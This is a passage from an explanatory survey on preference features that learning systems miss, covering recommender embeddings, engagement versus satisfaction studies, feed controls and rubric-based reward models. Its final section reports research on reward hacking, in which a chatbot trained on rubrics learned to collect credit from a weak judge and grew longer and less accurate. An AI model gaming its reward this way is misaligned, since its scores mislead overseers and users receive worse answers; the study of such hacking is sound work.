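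where γ describes how readily it mentions that feature in general. With γ = −2, the probability is 21% when the letters are equal and 50% when Δ is 2. Silence about a feature is therefore evidence that the letters are similar in that respect. This method recovered all the planted features. It shows that a model can find how the letters differ, which is easier than finding which differences matter to an employer.

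In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) asked a language model for reasons to choose each option in many pairs of films or responses to moral dilemmas, and condensed the reasons into ten features for each domain, such as a film's emotional depth. In experiments with 899 people, a preference model that used these features predicted unseen choices better than one that used random directions in the same embedding. The features therefore capture something people care about, but better prediction doesn't show how many of a person's reasons are missing. The features accounted for 14–17% of the variation between options in films, wines and moral dilemmas, but they may still cover most of what matters, because many differences between two films may matter to nobody.

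A named feature can also predict people's choices even if they don't use it to choose. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) fitted weights to features that a language model had found in written responses. In one dataset of human preferences, the largest weight went to "conveys surprise or unexpectedness". Readers may like surprise, or they may like jokes, which are often surprising. If they like jokes, the weight on surprise is inflated by the same error that inflated the laptop weight to 0.76, but the feature's plausible name makes the error harder to notice.

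Even with the right list of features, a language model may misjudge how much each one matters. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) found that context shifts language models' choices much as it does people's, but that the models differ from people in how sensitive they are to individual features. This favours ALGAE's approach of taking the weights from demonstrations.

### The right name with the wrong measurement

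In ALGAE's arm simulation, the scene description located the person only by a single point at their centre. Code could compute the cup's distance from that point but not from the person's face, and a cup at head height can be far from the centre but very close to the face. *Masked IRL* treats distance from the person and distance from the face as separate features, since a user may care about only one. Before relying on a new feature, the robot could show the user a few positions that the feature rates as equally close and ask whether she agrees.

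Features that require judgement are harder to check. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) compared automatic labels with experts' labels on short texts. An embedding-based method matched a language model at recognising topics and exclamation marks, but did much worse on sentiment, politically charged language and metaphor. The paper therefore uses code for properties with a clear formula and a language model for subjective ones. It warns that labelling errors carry over into the conclusions researchers draw from the features.

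Some preferences are hard to put into words. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* suggests that fast movements and soft objects may need input other than language. A user who can't describe how a towel should hang might still be able to use a feature trace to show the robot.

### Can a suggestion lead the user?

A person who can't explain her choice may accept a reasonable explanation someone offers her. In Wojtowicz and colleagues' experiments, people saw statements about their supposed preferences after each choice and could confirm, remove or edit them. Someone who picked a film for its lead actor might read that she likes emotional depth and agree. She could reject every statement but had no way to add the actor as a reason.

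The edits improved predictions of unseen choices, so people weren't just approving whatever they read. Participants also preferred the resulting profiles, but that is weaker evidence, because a fluent description can feel accurate when it isn't. In the counterfactual study, when a concept mattered to the task, people rejected the suggestion that it was irrelevant 79% of the time. In the other 21% of cases, they may have been influenced by the suggestion or confused about the task.

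Neither study measured that influence directly. Researchers could measure it by showing some people a plausible but false reason for their choice, showing others none, and comparing what both groups choose later. Until then, a cautious design would have the robot ask the user for her own reason before offering one, and always include "something else" among the answers.

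## What errors do recommender systems make about attributes they do not represent?

The robots in the earlier sections learn from one person at a time, and that person can give a reason if asked. A recommender system, which picks the videos, products or posts that someone sees, usually has only a log of what its users clicked, watched or bought. It learns its own features by compressing that log, and it may discard an attribute that few people act on. If people's clicks don't depend on an attribute at all, the log contains no information about it, so a better compression method won't help.

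### From clicks to embeddings

The log is a table with a row for each user and a column for each item. The entries can be ratings, but *BPR* (2012) points out that most real-world feedback is implicit, such as clicks, viewing times and purchases, which software can record without asking anyone. A common way to learn from the table is matrix factorisation. The software gives each user u a list of d numbers, p_u, and each item i a list of the same length, q_i. It predicts each entry of the table by a dot product:

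score(u, i) = p_u·q_i

One standard method starts with random numbers. It keeps the item lists fixed while it finds the user lists that best fit the table, then keeps the user lists fixed while it finds the best item lists, and repeats. The formula is the same as the cup robot's reward, with q_i as the features and p_u as the weights, but here the software learns both. Google's recommender lesson *Collaborative filtering* explains that nobody has to design the features by hand.

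In this invented table, 1 means that a user liked a film and −1 means that she disliked it:

| User | English comedy | French comedy | English thriller | French thriller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Ben | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Carl | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dina | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Eva | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

Four users choose by genre, and Eva chooses by language. If d = 1, the best fit gives each comedy the number 1 and each thriller −1. Ana and Ben get 1, Carl and Dina get −1, and Eva gets 0. This reproduces the first four rows and predicts 0 throughout Eva's row, for a total squared error of 4. If the single number represented language instead, it would fit Eva's row but miss the other sixteen entries, for an error of 16.

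The two comedies now have the same embedding, so language has become a missing feature. The software cannot rank the French comedy above the English one for Eva by changing her number, however many French films she likes from now on. It would have to relearn the item embeddings with more dimensions. Two are enough here, because the number of dimensions needed to reproduce a table exactly is its rank, as Weller and colleagues note. A developer who looked only at the average error would see that one dimension explains 80% of the squared ratings, and might not notice that the other 20% all belong to one person.

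### What a shortage of dimensions does

Real recommenders use many more dimensions, but they also have far more items. Ohsaka and Togashi (2023), in *Curse of "Low" Dimensionality in Recommender Systems*, prove that a dot-product system with n items and d dimensions can produce at most n^min(K, 2d) different top-K lists. With 1,000 items and two dimensions, that is at most 10¹² of the roughly 10³⁰ possible top-ten lists. They also prove that, for well-placed items, the number of lists the system can produce grows exponentially with d, so adding dimensions can greatly increase it.

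Their other theorem is about popularity. Suppose a user's vector ranks every hit above every niche item. Any item whose embedding lies between those of the hits must also rank above the niche items. For example, if two hits score 5 and 3, an item halfway between them scores 4. The niche items all score below 3, so this item outranks them even if nobody has ever liked it. The theorem identifies a cone of such items around the hits, which widens as the number of hits or niche items grows.

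Ohsaka and Togashi then trained matrix factorisation models on film ratings from MovieLens (20,108 films), the Million Song Dataset (41,140 songs) and Epinions (3,423 items). On all three, the models with the fewest dimensions recommended items that were much more popular, and ranked items less accurately. Accuracy stopped improving at about 1,024 dimensions for films but kept improving with larger models on the other two datasets. On the film and Epinions data, models with more dimensions also recommended a larger part of the catalogue and spread their recommendations more evenly. Some pairs of models were almost equally accurate but differed a lot in these respects. A developer who compared only accuracy might choose the smaller model because it is cheaper to run.

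Narrow recommendations also affect the data that a system collects next. In one simulation, a model started with half of each user's records. In each round, it recommended 50 new items to each user and was retrained with data on which ones the user had liked. On the film data, models with 128 and 256 dimensions did worse than one with 64 in the first round, but better after that. The usual academic test covers only the first round. On the song data, the 64-dimensional model collected data on only a small proportion of the songs, so it would learn little about an attribute found mainly in the others.

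The counting theorem can't explain this last result by itself, because at 64 dimensions it puts no limit on lists of 128 items or fewer. Where training places the items probably matters more. *How Do Recommendation Models Amplify Popularity Bias?* (2024) finds that training prioritises the strongest pattern in the table, which favours popular items, and tends to underestimate weaker patterns. Using fewer dimensions makes the strongest pattern even more dominant.

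### Interests that rarely go together

A user whose interests are each common can still get poor recommendations if few people share the combination. *The Stereotyping Problem in Collaboratively Filtered Recommender Systems* (Guo, Krauth and colleagues, 2021) attributes this to how training positions items. If most people who like one item dislike another, training places the two items' embeddings far apart, and no single user vector can be close to both.

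Guo and colleagues call a set of K items jointly accessible if some user vector would give exactly those items the K highest scores. Adding up the item embeddings in each possible set of K items gives one point per set. A set is jointly accessible if and only if its point is a corner of the convex hull of these points, which is the smallest convex shape that contains them all.

In one example, four items have embeddings (2, 4), (−2, 2), (−3, −1) and (3, −3). Each item can rank first for some user, but items 1 and 3 can never be anyone's top two. Their embeddings add up to (−1, 3), which equals 60% of the sum for items 1 and 2, plus 20% of the sum for items 2 and 3, plus 20% of the sum for items 3 and 4. For any user, the combined score of items 1 and 3 is therefore a weighted average of the combined scores of those three pairs, so at least one of those pairs scores at least as high. A user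 who loves only items 1 and 3 will never see just those two at the top, whatever ratings she gives.

To measure the effect on such users, Guo and colleagues simulated 20,000 people and 500 items in five topics. One topic was unlike the others, and only a minority of 20% of users liked it. Each of these users also liked one of the mainstream topics just as much. The researchers trained a standard matrix factorisation model on the ratings and looked at the two items it ranked highest for each person:

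| Top two items for minority users | Trained model | Users' true tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Share of items from the minority topic | Over 99% | About 45% |
| Share of pairs that cover two topics | 0% | 30% |

The fault was in the form of the model's score, which could not express liking both topics even though the model had embeddings for each. Only about 35% of the pairs that combined a minority item with a mainstream one were accessible, even to a hypothetical user who liked just those two items.

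The 400 most popular films in the MovieLens 10M dataset form 79,800 pairs. Only 8.1% of these pairs appeared as the top two recommendations for any of almost 70,000 users, though 89% of the films appeared in someone's top two. The most similar films appeared together almost 100 times as often as the least similar. Part of this difference may reflect what people like, since the viewers' true tastes are unknown. In a simulation where tastes were random, perfect recommendations would have covered 53.5% of the pairs, but the trained model covered 35.7%.

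### When the log never held the attribute

Suppose a user watches two videos to the end. She is glad to have seen one and wishes she had skipped the other, but both leave the same entry in the log. If this is true of everyone who watches them, the videos have identical columns in the table, and no number of dimensions can distinguish them. A system that maximises watching will then recommend both equally. In the earlier example with four attributes, well-being was missing from the recommender's objective, and here the data needed to add it are missing too.

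Behaviour carries some information about satisfaction. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, asked users of a short-video app whether they were satisfied with what they were watching. Those who said they were dissatisfied engaged significantly less with that video than they usually did. But the connection can be weak. Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Retentive Relevance*, asked more than 63,000 people on a large social media platform how likely they were to return for more posts like the one they had just seen. Likes, comments and other standard signals were each only weakly related to the answers (mutual information below 0.15). According to Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026), only 48.3% of the videos that the company's earlier rules identified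 as matching someone's interests actually did.

People may also click on things they would rather not see. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested this on Twitter (now X), whose algorithm at the time predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it. In February 2023, they recruited 806 users in the United States. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which list each came from. One question was whether they wanted to see tweets like the one they were rating.

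The differences below are in standard deviations, and a positive number means that the algorithm's tweets scored higher than the most recent ones:

| Outcome | Difference | p |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 | < 0.001 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents | +0.24 | < 0.001 |
| Reader's feelings about those opponents | −0.17 | < 0.001 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all topics | +0.06 | 0.022 |
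| Reader wants such tweets, political only | −0.18 | 0.005 |

Overall, people slightly preferred the algorithm's choices, so engagement was a somewhat useful signal. But they liked the political tweets it chose less than the ones a chronological list would have shown them. Earlier experiments at Twitter had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform. An angry political tweet can hold someone's attention even if she doesn't want more like it, and a record of her engagement doesn't show whether she does.

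Milli and colleagues also re-ranked about twenty tweets for each reader by whether she said she wanted them, and kept the top ten. The resulting list was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other political side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on her opponents were about as common as before. Stated preferences therefore have omissions too, since what a reader wants to see may be bad for public debate. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without such hostility, the list contained much less of it and did not tilt further towards the reader's own side.

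This part of the study was exploratory. There were few tweets to choose from, and the engagement algorithm had selected about half of them. The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users overall. The study covered a single point in time, so it can't show how either kind of ranking would change what people post over time.

A smaller study found a similar conflict over the quality of news. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, interviewed 20 Americans under 25 who said they wanted high-quality content but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources. When participants chose posts for an imaginary person's feed, they found the results more satisfying than a feed designed to maximise engagement, and the sources were more reliable. The study excluded people without this conflict,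 so it doesn't show how common the conflict is.

### Do larger embeddings help?

Adding dimensions is the obvious remedy when compression has discarded an attribute. *Learning Sparse Representations of Multimodal Content for Enhanced Cold Item Recommendation* (2026) represents each product by an embedding of its content, and each user by the average embedding of the products they have interacted with. Increasing the embeddings from 64 to 384 dimensions improved a standard measure of ranking quality by 32.6%. Accuracy fell at both sizes as users' interests covered more kinds of electronics, but it fell more with 64 dimensions. Most users were interested in at least three kinds.

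The stereotyping problem is harder to fix. Guo and colleagues tried up to 128 dimensions, which made predicted ratings more accurate but did not make the recommended pairs more varied. At higher dimensions, they could construct a suitable user vector for most pairs of items. The larger models could therefore express most of the combinations, but standard training did not produce those vectors.

*Expand More, Shrink Less* (2026) discusses a related problem, in which a large model uses few of its dimensions. It measures this by effective rank, the total squared size of a table divided by the part that the strongest pattern explains. For the five film viewers, the effective rank is 20/16 = 1.25, although the table has two independent patterns. A model with hundreds of dimensions can also have a low effective rank, and then it can't express some fine distinctions.

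### Several vectors for each user

Guo and colleagues propose giving each user several vectors and scoring each item by whichever vector rates it highest. In their four-item example, a user with the vectors (0, 1) and (−1, 0) would score the items 4, 2, 3 and −3. Items 1 and 3 are now her top two, which was impossible with one vector. They prove that if each item can rank first for some user, K vectors per user are enough to make every set of K items jointly accessible.

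The proof shows that suitable vectors exist, but training may not find them. *MIMA* (2026) describes a common failure called interest collapse, in which a user's vectors become nearly identical and retrieve much the same items. *Unified Slate and Top-k User Modeling Under the Mixed Multinomial Logit Model* (2026) says it is unclear whether the vectors in current systems accurately capture a person's different preferences. According to *Multi-Interest Recommendation* (2025), a survey of the field, some systems merge the vectors into one before scoring, while others combine the recommendations that each vector produces. Merging the vectors brings back the limits of a single vector if the final score is still a dot product.

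### Recommenders that generate or read

A generative recommender produces suggestions directly, without comparing every item with one fixed user vector. *X-Rec Technical Report* (2026) describes a user who watches videos about vehicles and about cooking. A version of the system that relied on user vectors averaged the two interests, which produced a result in a region that matched neither. The next video the user liked was about vehicles, and its highest cosine similarity to that version's output was only 0.199, where 1 would mean the same direction. The generative version produced suggestions close to both interests. The developers selected this case, so it shows how the failure happens but not how often generation prevents it.

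A recommender can learn an attribute from an item's text when there are too few clicks to reveal it. A description that includes "in French" would identify the films Eva likes even if she were the only person who cared about the language. Platforms can also compute an attribute from the text of posts and use it in ranking. Northwestern University (2026) reported a two-month experiment that compared an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed and a feed that gave less prominence to very frequent posters and to posts likely to be toxic. The third feed reduced people's exposure to toxic content, and they enjoyed the platform as much as before. But an item's text doesn't describe the viewer's reaction, so it can't show directly whether she was glad to have watched.

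### Asking people whether they were glad

Surveys can supply that information, but only for a tiny fraction of what people see. Li and colleagues studied an app owned by the Chinese company Kuaishou. A questionnaire appeared on about 0.5% of video views, and people clicked on fewer than 2% of the questionnaires, which leaves less than one answer for every 10,000 views. Li and colleagues gave the answers their own set of parameters in the ranking model so that the behavioural data would not swamp them. In a seven-day test in two parts of the app, satisfied answers rose by 0.9% in one part and 0.5% in the other, while dissatisfied answers fell by 0.7% and 1.1% respectively.

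Meta trained a small model to predict whether people would say in a survey that a video matched their interests. When this model predicted a match, it was right 63.2% of the time, compared with 48.3% for the old rules. In a test with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ones fell by 6.8%. Engagement also increased in both companies' tests, which suggests that satisfaction and engagement often go together, but neither test shows what a platform would do when they conflict.

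The choice of question also matters. In Bakhshi and colleagues' study, people's answers about whether they would return for similar posts raised the accuracy of predictions of who came back the next day from 78% to 83%. Answers about whether a video had been worth their time, or had matched their interests, made no significant difference. The question about returning therefore helps a platform that wants people to come back, but someone might return out of habit to videos she regrets watching. In a 14-day test, a ranking that used predicted answers to the question about returning reduced "not interested" reports by 2.6% and increased sessions per user by 0.03%.

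Because survey answers are rare, these systems have to predict satisfaction for nearly everything they show. Meta's survey model predicts it from the main ranking model's predictions, the user's behaviour and the video's content. The survey gives the system a better target, but the model still can't distinguish between videos for which all of those inputs are the same. A fixed question also limits what a user can report. If she answers "dissatisfied" because a cookery video used a loud synthetic voice, the system learns that she disliked the video but not that the voice was the reason.

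## How can users tell a recommender about an attribute it never recorded?

A viewer who dislikes synthetic voices could say so, but the recommender would have to connect her words to something it can compute. If its catalogue lists the relevant facts, it can ask her which ones she means. Otherwise, it can look for traces of the attribute in its embeddings or have a language model examine the items themselves.

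### What does a buyer mean by "safe"?

A car catalogue may list airbags and brakes, but it can't list whether a car is safe, because buyers mean different things by the word. A parent may be thinking of child restraints, and someone who drives fast may be thinking of brakes and roll bars. Boutilier, Regan and Viappiani (2010), in *Simultaneous Elicitation of Preference Features and Utility*, developed a way to learn a buyer's definition and how much she cares about it at the same time. (Their earlier paper, *Online Feature Elicitation in Interactive Optimization*, assumed that the system already knew how much she cared.) They assume that a car is safe if it has a certain combination of catalogue attributes. The value of car x to the buyer is

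u(x) = r(x) + b·c(x)

where r(x) is the value of its ordinary attributes, c(x) is 1 if she would call the car safe and 0 if not, and b is the bonus she places on safety. At the start, the system doesn't know c and has only rough limits on b and on the weights in r.

It chooses a recommendation by minimax regret. A car's maximum regret is the most value the buyer could lose by taking that car instead of the best one for her, given everything she might still mean and want:

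MR(x) = max of u(x′) − u(x) over all other cars x′ and all c, b and r that fit her answers

The system recommends the car with the smallest maximum regret. In this invented example, it already knows r, and b lies between 0 and 8. "Safe" means either side airbags alone or side airbags with child-seat fittings.

| Car | Side airbags | Child-seat fittings | Value apart from safety | Maximum regret |
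|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | No | No | 10 | 6 |
| Q | Yes | No | 8 | 4 |
| R | Yes | Yes | 4 | 6 |

Q is the best choice for now. In its worst case, "safe" requires both attributes and is worth 8, so R would be worth 12 and Q only 8. R's advantage comes entirely from the safety bonus, so the system asks about the definition: "Do you consider car Q safe?" If she says yes, Q's maximum regret falls to 2. In the new worst case, she places no value on safety and would be better off with P. That loss comes from the ordinary attributes, so the system asks whether she prefers P or Q. If she picks Q, the bonus must be at least 2, and Q is the best car for her.

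The system never had to find out exactly how much she values safety. It also wouldn't need to ask whether a safe car must have anti-lock brakes if all three cars had them. In a similar example from Boutilier and colleagues, a buyer's definition of a safe car requires side airbags, but no car in her price range has them, so the rest of her definition doesn't matter.

The experiments compared several ways of choosing questions, using simulated buyers, 20 yes-or-no attributes and about 2,100 available products. The best strategy mixed the two kinds of question, as in the example, and halved the maximum regret in about 12 questions. The buyer's actual loss fell much faster, to about 3% of the initial regret after 10 questions. On average, the system found the best product after about 35 questions, often well before it could prove that no other product was better. When definitions were longer,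 strategies that tried to learn the whole definition did significantly worse than those that asked only about the leading candidates.

The method treats every answer as certain, so one careless reply from a real buyer could rule out the definition the buyer has in mind. It also works only for concepts that the software can compute from the catalogue once it knows the definition. "Safe" is one of these, so it is not strictly a missing feature, whereas "beautiful" probably is. For properties like beauty, Boutilier and colleagues suggest learning from many users' behaviour instead.

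### Finding a direction for a word

No catalogue can definitively list which films are funny or violent. Göpfert, Haig and colleagues (2022) call such properties soft attributes in *Discovering Personalized Semantics for Soft Attributes in Recommender Systems*. They look for these attributes in embeddings that a recommender has already learned from ratings, using concept activation vectors, which are directions in a model's internal space that correspond to human concepts.

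To find a direction, they use tags, the short labels that some viewers attach to films. If a viewer has tagged film i "violent" and given film j only other tags, the software assumes that she finds i more violent than j. It then looks for a vector v that puts such pairs in the right order, by minimising

sum of log(1 + exp(−v·(qᵢ − qⱼ)))

plus a penalty that keeps v from growing too long. The vectors qᵢ and qⱼ are the films' embeddings, and v·qᵢ is film i's violence score. This is the Bradley-Terry model again, with violence in place of reward.

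Suppose film X has the embedding (3, 1), film Y has (1, 2), and the direction v for "violent" is (1, 0). X then scores 3 for violence and Y scores 1. For a user with the vector (1, 1), X scores 4 and Y scores 3, so the recommender ranks X first. If she asks for something less violent, the recommender subtracts a multiple of v from her vector. Subtracting v once gives (0, 1), so Y now scores 2 and X scores 1, and the ranking changes without any retraining.

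A straight direction implies that each user wants either as much violence as possible or as little as possible. To allow for people who like a moderate amount, Göpfert and colleagues also search the earlier layers of a neural network, where a direction can correspond to a curve in the final embedding.

### One word, several meanings

Two viewers may agree that one film is more violent than another but disagree about whether either deserves the tag. The software compares only films that the same viewer has tagged, so this disagreement doesn't distort the direction. But interpreting "that's not violent" requires a separate threshold for each viewer.

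Fitting a direction to a word is harder when people use the word in different senses. One viewer may call slapstick funny, while another reserves the word for dry political satire. The software therefore divides viewers into groups and fits a direction for each group. It then moves each viewer to the group whose direction best explains her tags, refits the directions, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. It keeps adding groups until another one would barely improve the fit.

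For 164 common tags in the MovieLens data, the best methods put 80–82% of unseen pairs in the right order. One of these methods reached about 90% for "sci-fi" but only 78% for "funny". To test whether the software could separate different senses of a tag, the researchers replaced the tags "zombies", "ghosts" and "vampires" with "monsters", and had each viewer's "monsters" tags stand for only one of the three. The same method ordered 72% of pairs correctly when it used a single direction for "monsters" and 89% when it used several.

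Göpfert and colleagues also compared their directions with the judgments of 100 people who had rated popular films as more or less violent, funny and so on. On a scale from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (perfect agreement), one direction per word scored 0.20 and several scored 0.39. Some of the gain may be artificial, because the researchers assigned each person to the direction that best fitted her judgments. Training on people's direct comparisons instead of tags worked better, scoring 0.52 with one direction and 0.67 with several, although this test covered more words.

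Recommendations improved as users asked for films that were "more funny" or "less violent", but these users were all simulated. In the test based on MovieLens, they also meant each word exactly as the software interpreted it, which real users often wouldn't.

### Attributes with no direction

This method can find an attribute only if the embedding has retained information about it. Göpfert and colleagues added an artificial tag for whether a film came out in an odd or even year, which presumably has no effect on how much anyone likes it. None of their methods ordered more than 59% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

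They consider this useful because a word without a direction is unlikely to help people express their preferences. That may be true for most users but false for a few. In the last section's example, a one-number embedding gave the English and French comedies the same value, so every possible v gives them the same score. No number of tags could therefore produce a direction for "French", the only attribute Eva cares about. The tags would still identify the French films, but the software would have to use them directly.

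### Describing a feed in plain language

A language model can read each item and judge it against what the user asked for, so it doesn't depend on the embedding. Large platforms have started to take requests in plain language. *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that since October 2026 Facebook users have been able to add or remove interests by typing a prompt. Instagram brought personalisation controls to its main feed in June, but according to *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now* (Bell, 2026), people can't use them to see more posts from accounts they follow.

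*Bonsai* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with similar controls for Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build feeds. The system turns a user's written description into a list of sources and preferences, which the user can edit. A language model then scores each post from 0 to 10 against those preferences, and the system removes posts that score 0. Seven annotators compared 420 posts from 14 randomly chosen feeds with the users' instructions. They judged 70% of the posts relevant and 16% irrelevant, and thought another 7% should have been excluded. The feeds therefore mostly followed the instructions, but the annotators couldn't know whether the instructions captured what each user wanted.

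Users often don't mention such an attribute. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a sports fan who asked for scores, injury reports and trade rumours, and got a feed that was mostly about soccer. The fan had not thought to say which sports. In response to a language model's question, the fan named American football, basketball, baseball and mixed martial arts, and liked the new feed much better.

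This exchange was part of an experiment with 400 people. Each of them first described a feed unaided. Half then answered a language model's questions about the feed's purpose, its topics and the qualities they wanted in a post. The other half wrote a second description after reading instructions that covered similar points. Everyone then rated the top 20 posts from both of their feeds:

| Second description | Preferred the second feed | No preference | Preferred the first feed |
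|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | 48% | 23% | 29% |
| Written instructions | 33% | 37% | 28% |

The preference for the interview feeds was statistically significant (p = 0.004), while the instructions made no significant difference. The share of posts people liked rose from 50% in their original feeds to 56% in the interview feeds, and the share they disliked fell from 28% to 22%. These gains are modest and come from one session with a fixed collection of posts.

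The interview could also elicit more preferences than the available posts could satisfy, so the less important preferences diluted the main one. Some people found the resulting feeds repetitive, and one *Star Wars* fan got posts that had nothing to do with *Star Wars*. Popowski and colleagues point out that their interviewer didn't know which posts were available. The car-buying method avoids this problem because it asks only about differences that could change which available products it recommends. A feed interviewer could similarly search for posts first and then ask about their differences.

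### Do people use these controls?

In the *Bonsai* study, 15 people used their feeds for a median of 11 days. Four worked hard to improve them and thought it was worth the effort. Five were happy with their first attempt and changed little. The other six were disappointed with their first feed, and either stopped using it or built a new one that suited them better. Fourteen of the 15 were academics, and a third already used custom feeds, so the general public might be less willing to put in the effort.

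People seem to find it easier to react to a post than to describe what they want. In *Pilot*, Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan (2025) gave ten people several controls for the same feed in a session of about 75 minutes. When all the controls were available, nine people used the buttons for seeing more or fewer posts like the current one, and only four wrote a request in plain language. Most of the other six had already got what they wanted with the other controls.

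But a button doesn't record the reason for a reaction. One participant pressed "rarely show" on posts in a language they couldn't read, and the system inferred that they disliked art and design. As with the inflated laptop weight, the system attributed the reaction to a feature it recorded, when the cause was one it didn't. Labels inside each post helped, because people could click on the topic they were reacting to. For example, one post was about both Elon Musk and podcasts, and a participant wanted less of one and more of the other.

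Plain-language requests failed in a different way. *Pilot*'s language model turns each request into rules for the user to approve, rather than judging posts itself. When someone asked for academic papers, it suggested the keyword "academic", which few papers would contain. Matching posts by topic instead of exact words helped with some requests, but participants still couldn't ask for a genre or for sources they trusted. Six of the ten wanted more variety or balance. These are properties of the whole feed, so a system that scores each post separately can't provide them, even if it interprets the request correctly.

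Some preferences are hard to put into words. One *Bonsai* user struggled to describe their sense of humour, and others wanted to give examples of posts they liked instead of written descriptions. Another user wanted to see less about a political conflict but felt it would be wrong to write that down.

Even a clear request can depend on information the system doesn't have. One *Bonsai* user asked for more people from their local area, but the system had no data on where accounts or posts came from. It suggested accounts anyway, without making clear that it couldn't meet the request. The user found the feed overwhelming and eventually replaced it with one about zines and print media, a topic the system could recognise from the posts.

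## Do reward models for language models have the same limit?

A language model can recognise a tone or a genre that no recommender's catalogue lists, and developers use this ability when they train chatbots. A reward model reads a request and an answer and scores the answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A network trained on a vast amount of text seems unlikely to lack a feature that people can describe in words. But developers often put something narrower, such as a checklist, between the network and the score, and this can again prevent the reward model from learning preferences that the designer's features cannot express.

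### A final layer on top of learned features

A language model turns text into an embedding, from which its final layer predicts the next word. To make a reward model, developers replace that final layer with one that outputs a score:

r(x, y) = v·e(x, y)

Here x is the request, y is the answer, e(x, y) is the embedding of the two together and v is a list of weights. The experiments in *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) use a reward model whose embeddings have 4,096 numbers. Developers use the Bradley-Terry formula to train the model on pairs of answers that people have compared.

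This is a weighted sum like the cup robot's, but with learned features. Developers often train the whole network, so comparisons can change the features as well as the weights, whereas the robot's features stayed fixed.

A reward model can still miss a preference in three ways. The embedding may not record the relevant difference between two answers, or may record it in a form that a weighted sum can't use. A developer may define the reward by a fixed list of attributes or criteria that leaves some qualities out. And a system that adapts to individuals may describe all of them with a small set of shared features.

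If the developer trains only v, the reward model has the same limit as the robot with a frozen encoder. Training the whole network removes that limit, but the model still can't use hidden context, such as who gave the feedback or whether the advice worked when someone followed it.

### Scoring an answer with a checklist

Some systems score a fixed set of attributes, such as harmlessness and conciseness, and add up the scores with weights. A rubric is more specific, because it lists criteria for one particular request. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific questions, using reference answers as a guide. A second language model, the judge, checks an answer against the criteria, and the reward is

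R = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

where cᵢ is 1 if the answer meets criterion i and 0 if it doesn't. An essential criterion has a weight of 1, an important one 0.7 and an optional one 0.3.

Suppose someone asks how to treat mild food poisoning at home, and the rubric has three criteria: telling the reader to drink fluids (essential), listing the signs that call for a doctor (important), and suggesting bland food (optional). A short, accurate answer that meets the first two scores 1.7/2 = 0.85. A longer answer that meets all three but also gives a dangerous dose of a medicine scores 1. No positive weights can rank the accurate answer first, because the rubric has no feature for accuracy, even though the judge may know the correct dose.

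The weighted sum causes a separate problem. An answer that mentions only fluids scores 0.5, and so does one that leaves out fluids but covers the other two points. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) warns that a model can learn to make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting easier ones. In that case the rubric has the right criteria but combines them in the wrong way. One alternative is to give credit only when an answer meets a whole group of criteria.

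Rubrics improved training in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments. They evaluated a small language model on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The model scored 23.9% when its training reward was a judge's rating from 1 to 10, and 35.9% when the judge also saw a rubric for each question. The score was 32.0% when the language model wrote the rubrics without reference answers. In a separate comparison, a fixed list of generic criteria, such as being concise and correct, did worse than rubrics written for each question. Gunjal and colleagues attribute this to requirements and common mistakes that the generic list missed.

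However, HealthBench also uses rubrics, so it could omit the same qualities as the training rubrics. The model's scores also rose on a multiple-choice science test. This is better evidence of a real gain, but the test can't measure whether longer answers became less accurate or harder to read.

### What happens to the qualities a rubric omits?

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with *Rubrics as Rewards*, tested this. The researchers used rubrics to train a small chatbot on medical and scientific questions, then had three much stronger language models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, judge its answers.

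They first separated the judge's mistakes from the rubric's omissions. With a weak judge, the chatbot learned to get credit it didn't deserve. Early in the medical training, all three strong models rejected 39% of the criteria the chatbot had just started to get credit for, and by the end they rejected 65%. With a stronger judge, this share stayed between 15% and 21%.

The better judge did not solve the whole problem. When the three strong models used the rubrics, they preferred the trained chatbot's medical answers to those of the original chatbot on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubrics, they preferred the original chatbot's answers on 78.4%. Their ratings without the rubrics, on a seven-point scale, show what had changed:

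| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

This resembles the recommender that raised revenue and engagement but reduced diversity and well-being. About 90% of the rubrics' total weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Less than 9% rewarded them for being correct or for avoiding something undesirable. During training, the share of "contains something" criteria that the chatbot met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its answers grew longer and included more false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that listing the facts an answer should include is far easier than listing all the ways it could mislead.

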